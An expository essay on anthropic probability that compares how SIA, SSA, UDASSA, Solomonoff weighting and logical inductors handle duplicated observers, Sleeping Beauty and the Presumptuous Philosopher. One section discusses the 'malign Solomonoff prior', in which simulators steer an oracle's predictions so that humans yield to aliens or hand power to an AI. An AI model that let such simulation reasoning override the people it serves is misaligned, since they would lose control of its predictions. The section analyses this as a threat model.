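Finney says that an experience gains weight when more copies of it exist. How much weight it gains matters for the Presumptuous Philosopher, who uses SIA to favour one theory over another by a trillion to one because it has a trillion times as many observers. Suppose theories T1 and T2 take the same number of bits to describe, but there is one copy of you under T1 and a trillion under T2.

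Charlie Steiner worked through this case on LessWrong. Number the copies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Writing the number k in binary takes about log₂ k bits, so copy k gets a weight of about 1/k. The total for T2 is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10^12 ≈ 28,

compared with 1 for T1. T2 is therefore 28 times as likely, not a trillion times. Steiner noticed that this result has an odd feature. If both theories have ten times as many copies, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and with a trillion copies in T1 and a trillion trillion in T2 they fall to about 2 to 1. Yet the ratio between the two populations is the same in all three cases.

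Some readers replied that the weights of 1/k are not allowed, because the machine reads its program one bit at a time and needs a way to detect where the copy's number ends. One suitable code writes the number in binary and puts a 0 in front for every digit after the first, so 1 is written as 1, 2 as 010, and 4 as 00100. Copy 1 then gets a weight of 1/2, copies 2 and 3 get 1/8 each, copies 4 to 7 get 1/32 each, and the total never exceeds 1. If T1's single copy also has the number 1, T2 is less than twice as likely as T1, however many copies T2 contains. The weights in any such self-delimiting code add up to at most 1, so extra copies can increase the odds by at most a constant factor.

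Another reader objected to using numbers of different lengths, because the order of the copies is arbitrary. T1 has only one copy, so it needs no number. A program for T2 can find all the copies and use 40 bits to choose one, which gives each copy a weight of 2^-40. The trillion copies have a total weight of about 0.9, compared with 1 for T1's single copy, so the theories are almost equally likely.

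Someone could also locate a copy by its coordinates in space. If the two universes are the same size, an address takes the same number of bits in both, and the trillion copies in T2 together have a trillion times the weight. But if T2's universe is also a trillion times larger, each address takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the gain. With this method, the copies' total weight therefore depends on how densely they are packed.

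| How a program picks out one copy | Odds of T2 to T1 |
|---|---|
| A number k with weight 1/k | about 28 to 1 |
| A number in the self-delimiting code | just under 2 to 1 |
| A search for all copies, then a choice with just enough bits | about 1 to 1 |
| Coordinates, with both universes the same size | a trillion to 1 |
| Coordinates, with T2's universe a trillion times larger | about 1 to 1 |

All these methods except the first correspond to actual programs, so the Solomonoff prior includes them and gives the most weight to those that take the fewest bits. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* compares two of them on a square grid of 0s that contains a single 1. Giving the coordinates of the 1 takes 2 × log₂ M bits if each side has M cells. Tomasik's program for searching every cell takes 560 bits, whatever the size of the grid, so searching is shorter once a side has more than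 2^280 cells, or about 10^84. A person is much harder to describe than a 1, but Tomasik suggests that a program might look for something simpler, such as person-sized regions that are about 60% water, and then use a number to choose among them. Nobody knows which method is shortest for a real person.

This problem arises even with a single simulated person. The simulation might run on a computer two atoms thick, which someone then splits into two working computers, each one atom thick. If programs find the simulation by pointing to a layer of atoms, two descriptions lead to it both before and after the split, so its total weight doesn't change. Shaving one layer off the original computer would therefore halve the person's weight, although the person would notice nothing. A program that first finds the computer and then tracks it over time avoids this result, because the thinner computer is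 just as easy to track. After a split, such a program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow.

### One third, one half or three eighths

Many participants in these discussions took the Solomonoff prior to support the answer of 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty. Heads leads to only one waking, so "heads" is enough to identify it. After tails, a program needs one more bit to specify the day. Heads therefore has a weight of 1/2, and the two tails wakings have 1/4 each.

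One defender of 1/3 points out that the same reasoning applies to "Tuesday". Beauty wakes on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, so "Tuesday" is also a complete description. Describing the tails-and-Monday waking takes two bits, but a program can give them in either order, and the two descriptions together have the same weight as a single one-bit description. All three wakings then have equal weight, and the probability of heads is 1/3.

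This argument leaves out some descriptions. Suppose a program's first bit determines whether the coin or the day comes first. A program that starts with the day could continue with "Monday, heads", and one that starts with the coin could continue with "tails, Tuesday".

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Day first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
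| Average | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The probability of heads is then 3/8, which neither side defends. It is 1/3 if every program has to give both the coin and the day, because the four combinations then start with equal probability, as in Ackermans's argument about the dream. Which answer the Solomonoff prior gives depends on the machine, and on a different machine the shortest description might not include the coin or the day.

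### Moments and histories

UDASSA assigns a weight to each moment separately and doesn't determine which later moment continues which earlier one. Suppose a machine copies you, and then copies the copy. If the three people who result are equally easy to find, UDASSA gives each a weight of 1/3. Halving the probability at each copying instead gives the original 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. UDASSA doesn't determine which of these probabilities someone about to enter the machine should use.

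In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a program prints a whole history of observations and then continues it. The program can read one more bit each time the person splits, which gives the three resulting people probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Or it can select one of them at the end and trace that person's history back to the beginning. This could give each person 1/3, but the program must also specify the time at which to look.

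Steiner's game in *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* shows what can go wrong when someone mixes the two approaches. A being called Omega tosses a coin and copies you on one of the two outcomes. Nobody can tell whether they are the uncopied person or one of the two copies. Someone who follows the argument for 1/2 assigns probability 1/2 to being the uncopied person and 1/4 to being each copy. Omega then offers everyone three deals in chocolate bars, and between the second and third it shoots one of the copies, chosen in advance.

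1. The uncopied person gains 2 bars and each copy loses 1.9. The expected gain is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1.9 = 0.05 bars, so everyone accepts.
2. The copy that will survive loses 0.5 bars and the copy that will die gains 1. The expected gain is 1/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, so everyone accepts again.
3. After the shooting, the uncopied person loses 2 bars and the surviving copy gains 2.1. Only one copy is left, so Steiner's reasoner no longer needs a bit to say which copy it is, and the probabilities become 1/2 and 1/2. The expected gain is 0.05, and everyone accepts.

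| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied person | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Copy that dies | −1.9 | +1 | – | −0.9 |
| Copy that survives | −1.9 | −0.5 | +2.1 | −0.3 |

Both copies lose some chocolate, and nobody gains any. Steiner concludes that Solomonoff induction goes wrong if its programs stand for physical universes. If they don't, he argues, there is less reason to use it against the Presumptuous Philosopher.

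The main reply is that the probabilities in the third deal are wrong. A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction covers a person's whole history, and some of the histories end with a shooting. Surviving rules these out but doesn't shorten the descriptions of the others. The remaining weights are 1/2 for the uncopied person and 1/4 for the survivor, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The expected gain from the third deal is then 1/3 × 2.1 − 2/3 × 2 = −0.63 bars, so everyone refuses it.

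Another reader replied that the deal to refuse depends on how a program finds people. If it uses coordinates, copying adds a second location, and all three people start with a probability of 1/3, so they should refuse the first deal. Steiner had in mind a program that finds a person by their history, and he suggested that a known survivor might not need an extra bit after the shooting. But if everyone knows in advance that copy number 0 will live, that copy is also easy to specify before the shooting and should have had more weight from the start.

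| Starting probabilities: uncopied, survivor, other copy | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | +0.05 | +0.125 | −0.63 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.60 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 1/2, 1/2, almost 0 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

Each row contains one bad deal. If the three people have probabilities u, s and d before the shooting, the values of the three deals at that point add up to −0.3s − 0.9d, which is negative whenever copying is possible. So at least one deal must look bad to anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem. The loss comes from recalculating the weights from scratch after the shooting. Solomonoff induction doesn't do this, but a person who applies UDASSA separately to each moment might.

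### A rule that doesn't count copies

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, discuss another rule based on histories. Like Adlam, they argue that physics doesn't settle how to divide credence among duplicates. If a machine duplicates Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room, physics gives no probability for which colour she will see. Outside observers can't measure that probability by repeating the experiment, so it has to come from some further rule.

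Müller had proposed such a rule in earlier work. Let x be the string of bits that describes Freya's present memory, and let y be a possible string of further observations. The probability of y is proportional to

M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x),

where M is the Solomonoff prior and xy is x followed by y. If x is a long run of 1s, more 1s are almost certain. If two possible continuations have the same length and neither has any pattern in common with x, they get approximately equal probabilities. The rule therefore agrees with the principle of indifference in some special cases, and the two coloured rooms could be one of them.

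The two rules disagree about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from random thermal motion. In a large enough universe, a vast number of them could have exactly Freya's memories. Almost all would soon observe nothing but noise, so the principle of indifference implies that Freya should expect noise too. Under the algorithmic rule, any particular string of noise has little weight because it has no pattern in common with her past. All the noisy continuations together also have little weight, because a program has to specify when the noise starts. If that took 40 extra bits, they would have about a trillionth of the weight of an ordinary future. The formula contains no term for the number of brains, so adding more makes no difference.

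Jones and Müller use this rule to show that cosmologists can't reject a theory just because it predicts many Boltzmann brains, since they must first decide how Freya should divide her credence. They don't argue that the rule is correct. It has the usual problems of the Solomonoff prior, including dependence on the choice of machine, and it is hard to accept that the number of copies never matters, especially for anyone who finds the one-third answer convincing.

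### Short addresses and conspicuous people

If a person's probability depends on how easy they are to find, irrelevant facts can matter a great deal. Tomasik objects that a rule much like UDASSA would make you more likely to be George Washington than a child in an obscure slave family of the same period. One reply is that "president" is a complicated concept, so a short program would probably use physical landmarks instead. But this doesn't remove the problem, because if programs find people by their place in a list, person number 1,000,000,000 may have far more weight than person number 1,842,017,023, whose number has a much longer description.

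Suppose a million copies of you are in numbered rooms, and each copy weights the rooms using the self-delimiting code from the copying example. The code gives room 1 half the total weight, so each copy should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if its room is number 1. At that price, the copies would together pay $500,000 and receive $1. A different code would favour some other room, and nothing about the people in the rooms justifies choosing one code over the other.

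Defenders can reply that some inequality is unavoidable. If infinitely many rooms contain a copy of you, they can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Weights that shrink as addresses get longer always have a finite sum. Defenders might want a code that treats ordinary numbers of people almost equally and penalises only enormous ones. But if that code gave each of a trillion copies nearly the same weight as a single copy in a smaller universe, the Presumptuous Philosopher's odds of a trillion to one would return.

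Another defence, given on the AI Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* page, is that the proposal is universal, because its likelihood ratio to any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the other assumption's complexity. For example, if the other assumption takes 30 bits to describe, UDASSA's probabilities are at least about a billionth of that assumption's. As with the choice of universal machine, this bound helps only in the long run. Someone who wakes in a numbered room may have nothing further to observe, and a bound of a factor of a billion rules out almost no answers.

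It also isn't obvious why UDASSA's random draw should pick an observer at all. Finney admits that "you are more likely to be an information object with high measure" seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, both of which may be much easier to specify than a person. He answers by considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This looks like a reference class, which UDASSA was supposed to make unnecessary. For someone who already has a particular set of experiences, a better answer is that only programs that print those experiences count, which excludes programs that print the number 3. The objection still applies to the broader claim that we should expect to be objects with high measure.

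Tomasik raises a related worry about solipsism, the view that nothing exists apart from one's own mind. A program could generate the whole universe, find you, and discard everything else. If a theory assigns every ordinary observer the full number of bits needed for a uniform random draw from the universe, this program may need fewer bits, because it can use a shortcut to find you. UDASSA avoids this form of the problem by letting the ordinary hypothesis use the same shortcut, but it can't rule out that some other solipsistic program is shorter still.

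### Simulators who want to be found

Intelligent beings could exploit these weights deliberately, and Christiano argues that this makes the Solomonoff prior "malign". The prior includes programs for very simple universes, some of which might contain advanced civilisations. Suppose one of these civilisations works out that people in another universe use the prior to make important decisions. It could then copy those people's observations to a place in its own universe that a short program can find. The copy would match the real observations up to the important decision and then continue in whatever way served the civilisation's interests.

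Suppose the honest program for your observations takes 200 bits to specify the universe and 50 bits to find you in it, for a total of 250. The simulators' program takes 180 bits to specify their universe and 30 to specify the conspicuous place. The simulators can imitate many different people, so it takes another 25 bits to specify that this output is yours. Their program is then 235 bits long, which gives it about 33,000 times as much weight as the honest program. But if specifying your output took 45 bits instead of 25, their program would be 255 bits long and have 1/32 of the honest program's weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

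David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* that this argument doesn't need the Solomonoff prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that predicts whether humanity's president will later approve of fighting an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. On ordinary evidence, fighting is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that a short simulation of an oracle in its position takes little compute, so there may be millions of these simulations for every real case. If the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to ours, they could make the simulated president approve only of giving in. An oracle that thinks it is probably in a simulation would then predict that the president will approve of giving in, and the real humans would give in.

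This version needs only a rule that counts copies. The Solomonoff version replaces the number of simulations with their weight, so a single simulation at an easily described place in a simple universe can count as much as millions of others. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. He says some weighting is necessary in an infinite universe, but he finds it "very wacky" to weight moments within a universe by the length of their descriptions. A friend of his who accepts the idea said that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for our souls, because it made us easier to point to. A reader replied that the hottest known objects are astronomical, so the example is factually wrong, but people near any other conspicuous object would also be easier to point to.

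Readers also questioned whether anyone could predict what the simulators want. If every aim is as likely as its opposite, the simulators' influence cancels out. Matolcsi replies that all possible simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that would work out what simulators want and provide it. Others pointed out that nobody has calculated the program lengths on which the Solomonoff version depends, and Matolcsi agrees that the arguments are informal and could easily be wrong. But if he is right about the structure the arguments share, replacing the Solomonoff prior wouldn't remove the problem, because anyone who used the new prior with SIA would still have to ask how many observers in their situation are simulations.

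## Can a logical inductor handle claims about who and where one is?

The anthropic rules accept prior probabilities from any source, so a logical inductor could supply them. But it assigns probabilities only to sentences whose truth value is fixed, such as "The googolth digit of pi is odd". "Today is Monday" can be true at one of Sleeping Beauty's wakings and false at the next. The prover also never removes a sentence from its list. If it listed "today is Monday" and, a day later, "today is not Monday", no plausible world would be left, and the theorems about logical inductors assume consistency.

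*0th person and 1st person logic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same difficulty with three robots that have sensors for red light. In a fully described world, one robot sees red and the other two don't, and no robot knows which one it is. "My sensor sees red" is true for one robot and false for the other two, so it doesn't pick out a set of worlds. A reader suggested adding a variable X for "which agent am I". The post's author replied that "X sees red" has no truth value without "for some X" or "for every X" in front of it. With either phrase added, the sentence has the same truth value for all three robots, so it doesn't help any of them work out which robot it is. The author prefers a second logic for experiences, with its own probabilities. A logical inductor has no such second logic, so it needs a different solution.

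### Asking whether such an observer exists

One solution is to drop the word "I". Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) replaces "I have these memories" with "somebody has these memories", whose truth doesn't depend on who says it. A logical inductor can assign a probability to that sentence if its axioms describe the physical world as well as arithmetic. It can then assign other claims probabilities conditional on that sentence, and the usual guarantees hold as long as the sentence is consistent with the axioms.

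This repair has few drawbacks if you have no exact duplicates. Armstrong argues that SIA is then just a Bayesian update on the fact that you exist, and that an outside observer who heard about you would make the same update.

Logical uncertainty already affects updates of this kind, as an analogy of Neal's shows. Suppose you have detailed photographs of a house that is in either India or Canada. An expert on building styles could tell which, but most people couldn't. Similarly, someone with enough knowledge could work out which parts of the galaxy might have produced a person with your memories, and planets anywhere else would then be irrelevant to whether you exist. The rest of us can't do this, so for us every additional earth-like planet makes it more likely that somebody has your memories. As an inductor worked out more consequences of its physics, it would stop counting planets in places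 that couldn't have produced such a person.

The length of the sentence is a practical difficulty. Neal's estimate of the number of possible memories implies that writing out one person's memories in full takes about 100 billion bits. A trader allowed n² steps on day n couldn't write that much before about day 316,000. Until some trader places an order for the sentence, its price is 0, and the convention for conditional prices assigns 1 to every claim conditional on it, and also to that claim's negation.

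This repair also assigns no probabilities to claims about where one is, including Beauty's claim that today is Monday. Like FNC, it gives an answer of 1/2 when the wakings are certain to be exactly alike.

### Giving the observer a name

Another repair adds a constant, c, to the inductor's language to stand for "this observer", with an axiom that c has exactly the evidence you have. "c wakes on Monday" is then true or false in every plausible world, and the prover can leave the sentence undecided for as long as necessary. If you read a number on your door, the prover adds an axiom that c is in that room. Because "now" keeps changing, each waking needs its own constant.

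Ordinary facts constrain the prices in what Adlam calls superficial self-location, such as wondering what time one woke up. In pure self-location, where all the candidates for c are in one world and have the same evidence, any prices that add up to 1 are consistent. If Sleeping Beauty wakes twice, prices of 0.90 for Monday and 0.10 for Tuesday satisfy the axioms as well as 0.50 for each. Axioms can specify what is true of c, but not what the price should be. The theorem on non-dogmatism sets a minimum for each candidate's limiting price, but the minimum halves with every extra bit needed to describe the candidate. Observers with shorter descriptions are therefore guaranteed a larger share, much as they are under UDASSA.

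The constant also favours the halfer side of the Sleeping Beauty debate. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty once if a remote digit of pi is odd and twice if it is even. Her credence that the digit is odd is now the price of an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. From the axiom about c she learns only that she wakes at some point, which she already knew on Sunday. If the researchers repeat the experiment with new digits that no efficient rule can predict, half of them odd, the prices of "odd" approach 1/2 with or without the constant. If Beauty then hears that it is Monday, and Monday and Tuesday had equal prices given an even digit, the conditional price of "odd" is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25), or 2/3.

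These are David Lewis's answers. Anyone who prefers 1/3 has to weight the worlds by their number of wakings in a separate step, because the axioms about c don't imply that weighting.

Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle gives similar results. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, so an agent can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents as powerful as itself. In one example, a machine tosses a coin. On tails it creates a man with a black beard, and on heads it creates one man with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate dark rooms. If specifying which of the two men one is takes one extra bit, the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 after seeing that its own beard is black. SIA gives 1/3 and then 1/2.

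This approach doesn't apply directly to Sleeping Beauty, because it assumes that an agent remembers all its observations. A reader suggested treating a memory wipe as the creation of a new agent, which gives 1/2, the same answer others drew from the Solomonoff prior. The approach assigns probabilities to strings of observations, and nobody seems to have adapted it to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences.

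### Weighting worlds by expected numbers of observers

It is also possible to keep self-location out of the market. The inductor prices only facts about worlds, including how many observers they contain, and a person applies SSA or SIA to the results. Under SIA, the credence in a claim A is

E(N if A holds, else 0) / E(N),

where N is the number of observers in one's own situation and E is the inductor's expected value. This formula is a construction for the present purpose, and no published source appears to state it. It combines Neal's way of writing SIA, as a ratio of observer counts weighted by prior probabilities, with the expected values that Garrabrant and colleagues define.

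The formula extends to claims about oneself if the numerator becomes the expected number of observers in one's situation for whom the claim is true. In the pi version of Sleeping Beauty, there is always one Monday waking, and the expected number of wakings is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so Beauty's credence that today is Monday is 1/1.5, or 2/3. This counts every waking in a world equally, which is the principle of indifference that Adlam rejects. For SSA, one replaces N with the fraction of the reference class that is in one's own situation.

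The inductor's expected values cover only quantities between 0 and 1. The fraction in SSA is always in this range, but N must have a known upper limit, B, so that one can use N/B instead. B cancels out of the ratio, but a large B can distort the answer for a very long time. Suppose two theories each have a price of 0.50 and imply 10^24 and 10^36 observers in one's situation. Dividing by 10^36 gives 10^-12 and 1. On day 1,000 the expected value can't distinguish steps smaller than 1/1,000, so it rounds 10^-12 up to 1/1,000. The formula then gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for the larger theory instead of a trillion to one, and it would take a trillion days to reach the right figure. With only two theories, one can avoid this by multiplying each theory's price by its number of observers.

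If the axioms set no upper limit on N, its expected value in the limit is infinite. The minimum probability of an unrefuted sentence halves with each extra bit of description, but a few extra bits can increase the number described by a far larger factor. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, gives the example of someone telling you that a Graham's number of copies of you are buried in your closet. Graham's number is far too large to write out in ordinary notation but takes only a few lines to define, so the claimed population grows faster than you can reduce your credence. Carlsmith regards this as a general problem with small probabilities of enormous numbers, which expected utility theory also has, and doesn't think it is a reason to abandon SIA. Adding an axiom that N is at most B avoids the problem, but the choice of B may then determine the answer.

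### Sleeping Beauty with a digit of pi

If the inductor prices "the digit is odd" at 0.50, SIA gives Beauty a credence of

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/3.

| Method | Digit is odd, on waking | Digit is odd, once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on somebody having her memories, wakings differ in detail | about 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Constant for "this observer", Monday and Tuesday priced equally if she wakes twice | 1/2 | 2/3 |
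| SIA applied to the inductor's prices | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA applied to the inductor's prices, class of Beauty's wakings only | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Scott Garrabrant once suggested, in a list of ideas that he did not entirely endorse, that Beauty should perhaps answer differently if a digit of pi replaces the coin. If a quantum event decides the coin toss and each outcome happens in some branch of reality, there are three actual wakings, one of them after heads, so she should answer 1/3. With a digit of pi, only one outcome is logically consistent, so one can't compare a single waking in one possible world with two wakings in another. The digit is the same whether or not she wakes, and she was certain to wake, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

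This argument is weaker than it seems, because if reality doesn't branch, an ordinary coin that has already landed also has only one actual outcome, so the three wakings never exist together for the coin either. The argument then only distinguishes branching quantum events from everything else, and Beauty's original coin may belong with the digit. A reader also pointed out that the difference depends on using the same digit every time. If each run uses a new digit, about a third of all wakings happen in runs with an odd digit, just as with coins.

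Neal treats the coin and the digit alike. He lists four reasons why scientific predictions are probabilistic: randomness in nature, ignorance of initial conditions, ignorance of our place in the universe, and inability to work out what a theory implies. A coin toss probably belongs under initial conditions and a digit of pi under the last heading, but Neal thinks the difference shouldn't affect these puzzles, provided the people involved don't already know the digit. (That proviso is easy to overlook. One participant in these discussions had seen the trillionth digit used so often that he looked it up. He found that it was a 2, and he put the probability of its being odd at about 0.05 in case he was confused.)

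His story of the sailor's child supports him, because it works with a digit and needs no claims about "I" or "today". Suppose the sailor has a child in both Lisbon and Oslo if the digit is even, and only in the city listed first in the guidebook if it is odd. An inductor that prices the digit and the order of the cities at 0.50 each, as independent claims, gives

P(odd | the woman in Lisbon has his child) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 1/3.

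This is ordinary conditioning on a fact about Lisbon. Anyone who rejects it because one value of the digit is impossible must also refuse to let a computer's printout change their credence in a mathematical claim. The example doesn't settle what Beauty should think, since someone could still deny that waking up is like being born in Lisbon. But the impossibility of one value is not a good reason to treat the digit differently.

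Self-locating evidence can bear on arithmetic even when the possible worlds contain the same number of observers. In *Forcing Anthropics*, a binary digit of pi determines how many copies of you wake in rooms of each colour. If it is 1, a billion wake in green rooms and one wakes in a red room. If it is 0, one wakes in a green room and a billion wake in red rooms. You wake in a red room. Because the total number of copies is the same in both cases, SIA agrees with SSA applied to all the copies, and both make 0 a billion times as likely as 1.

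### What repeated trials would teach the traders

A logical inductor learns from long sequences of sentences, so one might hope to settle the matter by repeating the experiment many times with unpredictable digits. Suppose half the digits in 1,000 experiments are odd. Beauty wakes 500 times in the odd-digit experiments and 1,000 times in the even-digit ones. At each waking, the researchers sell her a ticket that pays $1 if that experiment's digit is odd.

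If every ticket counts, she buys 1,500 tickets and collects $500, so the break-even price is 1/3. At 40 cents a ticket, she would pay $600 and lose $100 to the seller. If the researchers honour only one ticket per experiment and refund any other, she pays for 1,000 tickets and still collects $500. The break-even price is then 1/2, and at 40 cents she gains $100. Traders who exploited the mispricing would push the price towards 1/3 in the first market and 1/2 in the second.

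Both markets can use sentences with fixed truth values. For the first, we can number the wakings across the whole series and let the nth sentence be "The digit in the experiment containing waking n is odd." A trader can write this sentence quickly without knowing which experiment contains waking n. For the second, we can number the experiments and let the nth sentence be "The digit in experiment n is odd."

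The probabilities for the first few wakings differ from 1/3, though. Waking 1 must belong to experiment 1, so the probability that its experiment has an odd digit is 1/2. Waking 2 belongs to an experiment with an odd digit only if the digits in experiments 1 and 2 are both odd, which has probability 1/4. The next values are 3/8, 5/16 and 11/32, and they approach 1/3. The market's prices also approach 1/3 if the digits are hard enough to predict and the market has to price these sentences before the prover settles the earlier digits.

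So the inductor learns whichever frequency matches the list of sentences someone gives it. It can't determine whether Beauty should list experiments or wakings, which was the original disagreement. *0th person and 1st person logic* suggests that both numbers are correct, because 1/2 is the probability that the coin in fact landed heads and 1/3 is the probability of the experience of seeing heads. The two lists separate the numbers in a similar way without a second logic. But if Beauty wants a single credence for a single waking, she still has to choose, and with only one experiment the traders have no series to learn from.

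### A presumptuous mathematician

Suppose physicists know all the laws of nature, and the size of the universe depends on whether a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers below 10^100. Let C be the claim that it has one. If C is true, 10^36 observers are in the philosopher's situation, and if it is false, 10^24 are. The inductor gives C a probability of 0.50, and mathematicians are about to start work on it. The philosopher says their work is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the odds a trillion to one that C is true. Even if the inductor gave C a probability of one in a million, SIA would put the odds at about a million to one in favour.

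Like the physicists' experiment, a published refutation of C would still leave the philosopher confident in C. Even if arguments of that quality are wrong only once in a billion times, the philosopher's odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of C.

Neal's planet calculation is close to a real example, and he admits that it looks presumptuous to favour the larger answer by a factor of a million before the astronomer has checked her work. He compares it with a calculation that matches some precisely measured quantity, where great confidence before checking might be reasonable. The planet calculation has no measured quantity to match, and SIA favours the larger answer simply because it is larger.

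Neal also quantifies his point that the lack of contact with other species limits this preference. Let m be the number of other species you would expect to have prevented your existence or made themselves known to you. In a simple model, the probability that somebody has your memories is proportional to m × e^-m, other things being equal. If a calculation raises m from 0.1 to 1, this probability rises by a factor of about four, but if it raises m from 1 to 10, the probability falls by a factor of about 800. This limits the preference for claims that life is common, but not for claims like C, which make the universe larger without making it more crowded.

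Some people find the mathematical case worse than the physical one because SIA, as Carlsmith describes it, treats you as a possible person who happened to become actual. The additional observers in the larger physical theory could have existed even if the theory is false, but if C is false, its additional observers were never possible, and it is odd to say that you might have been one of them.

A second reason is that observer counts are the wrong kind of evidence for a theorem. *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?* argues that mathematicians who call an unproved statement probable are judging how likely it is that there are reasons for its truth. The number of observers is not a reason for an equation to have a solution.

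The second objection is weaker. A computer's printout doesn't explain why an equation has a solution either, yet people rightly accept it as evidence. If the development of the universe depends on C, observations of the universe can be evidence about C. The first objection is harder to dismiss. But a credence of 0.50 in C already gives weight to a world that may be impossible, so anyone who accepts that credence has to explain why the observers in that world shouldn't count. One answer is to adopt SSA, which doesn't favor a world for having more observers in total.

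SSA also has a version of this problem. In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, Haggstrom (2022) supposes that humanity is alone in the universe and certain to survive until the end of time. On one theory, time will last long enough for a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, for a trillion trillion trillion. By the reasoning of the Doomsday Argument, a philosopher who uses SSA is a trillion times more confident in the smaller number. If the length of time depends on C, the same philosopher becomes almost certain that C is false, again without doing any mathematics.

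Carlsmith recommends taking the original Presumptuous Philosopher seriously as a "good bullet", a conclusion that seems wrong but that we can accept to keep a theory simple and avoid worse conclusions. He compares it with the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that enough barely worthwhile lives are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. The argument from simplicity also applies to C, since a version of SIA that excluded mathematical claims would have to separate the physical from the mathematical parts of every theory. It is hard to see how to do this in Neal's planet calculation, where the rival theories are different approximations to one result.

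Accepting the conclusion carries a further risk with a logical inductor. C's price may still be above 0 on the day the prover refutes it. If that price is one in a billion, SIA gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of C, even though C has already been refuted.

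## How much error in the credences can an anthropic argument bear?

Although SIA can turn a tiny leftover price into near certainty of a refuted claim, it also gives much the same answer for a wide range of bad priors. Both facts follow from one formula. For two theories,

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of observer counts,

where the counts include only observers in one's own situation. The following figures are illustrative, and no published source appears to work them out.

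Suppose T2 has 10^12 times as many observers as T1, and the evidence supports even odds, but someone mistakenly assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 against T2. SIA then gives odds of 10^-3 × 10^12 = 10^9, or a billion to one for T2 instead of a trillion to one. The error of about 50 percentage points in the initial credence makes almost no practical difference.

For the presumptuous mathematician's claim C, by contrast, a tiny error in the credence makes the odds badly wrong. C had a credence of one in a million and implied 10^12 times as many observers, so SIA favoured it by a million to one. Suppose Peano arithmetic refutes C, but the prover hasn't yet found the refutation. The correct credence was then 0, so an error of one in a million led to million-to-one odds in favour of a false claim.

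| Right credence in the larger theory | Credence used | Difference | Right odds after SIA | Odds obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 10^12 to 1 for | 10^9 to 1 for |
| 10^-15 | 10^-6 | about 10^-6 | 1,000 to 1 against | 10^6 to 1 for |
| 0 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | certainty against | 10^6 to 1 for |

The important error is therefore the relative one, the factor by which the prior odds are wrong. The update leaves this factor unchanged, so prior odds that are wrong by a factor of 1,000 give posterior odds that are wrong by the same factor. In Sleeping Beauty the counts differ only by a factor of two, so small errors stay small. If Beauty gives the odd digit a credence of 0.45 instead of 0.50, her credence on waking is 0.29 instead of 0.33.

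Ordinary conditioning has the same sensitivity. Norton (2009), in *Cosmology and Inductive Inference*, imagines a physical constant with infinitely many possible values. Nobody knows which is right, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must shrink along the list. Suppose two neighbouring values happen to get 0.00095 and 0.00005. If we then learn that the constant has one of these two values, their probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, so an arbitrary difference of 0.0009 has grown to 0.9.

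Incoherent prices on a finite day can do similar damage. If C costs a millionth of a dollar and not-C costs $1, the prices add up to almost exactly 1. But the anthropic argument gives odds of a million to one in favour of C if it starts from the price of C, and certainty that C is false if it starts from 1 minus the price of not-C.

### Do the theorems give relative accuracy?

Most theorems about logical inductors guarantee that the difference between a price and its target eventually falls below any chosen margin. But SIA requires the price of a false claim to be much smaller than 1 divided by the ratio of counts.

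Suppose each sentence S_n is refutable and, if true, would imply 2^n times as many observers. If its price on day n is 1/n², the prices go to 0, as provability induction requires. But SIA's odds in favour of S_n are about 2^n/n². By day 40 they are nearly 700 million to one, and they keep growing.

A trader couldn't exploit this market by selling the overpriced tickets. Suppose it starts on day 2 with $1 and sells as many tickets as it can cover each day, and each sentence is refuted before the next day's sale. Its money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/n²) on day n. The product of all these factors is 2, so the trader never makes more than a dollar of profit.

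Two of the theorems bound prices by a factor. One sets a minimum price for unrefuted sentences, and the other shows that the limiting prices dominate the Solomonoff prior. But both apply only in the limit, involve an unknown constant, and only prevent prices from being too low. No known theorem guarantees the relative accuracy that SIA needs on a particular day.

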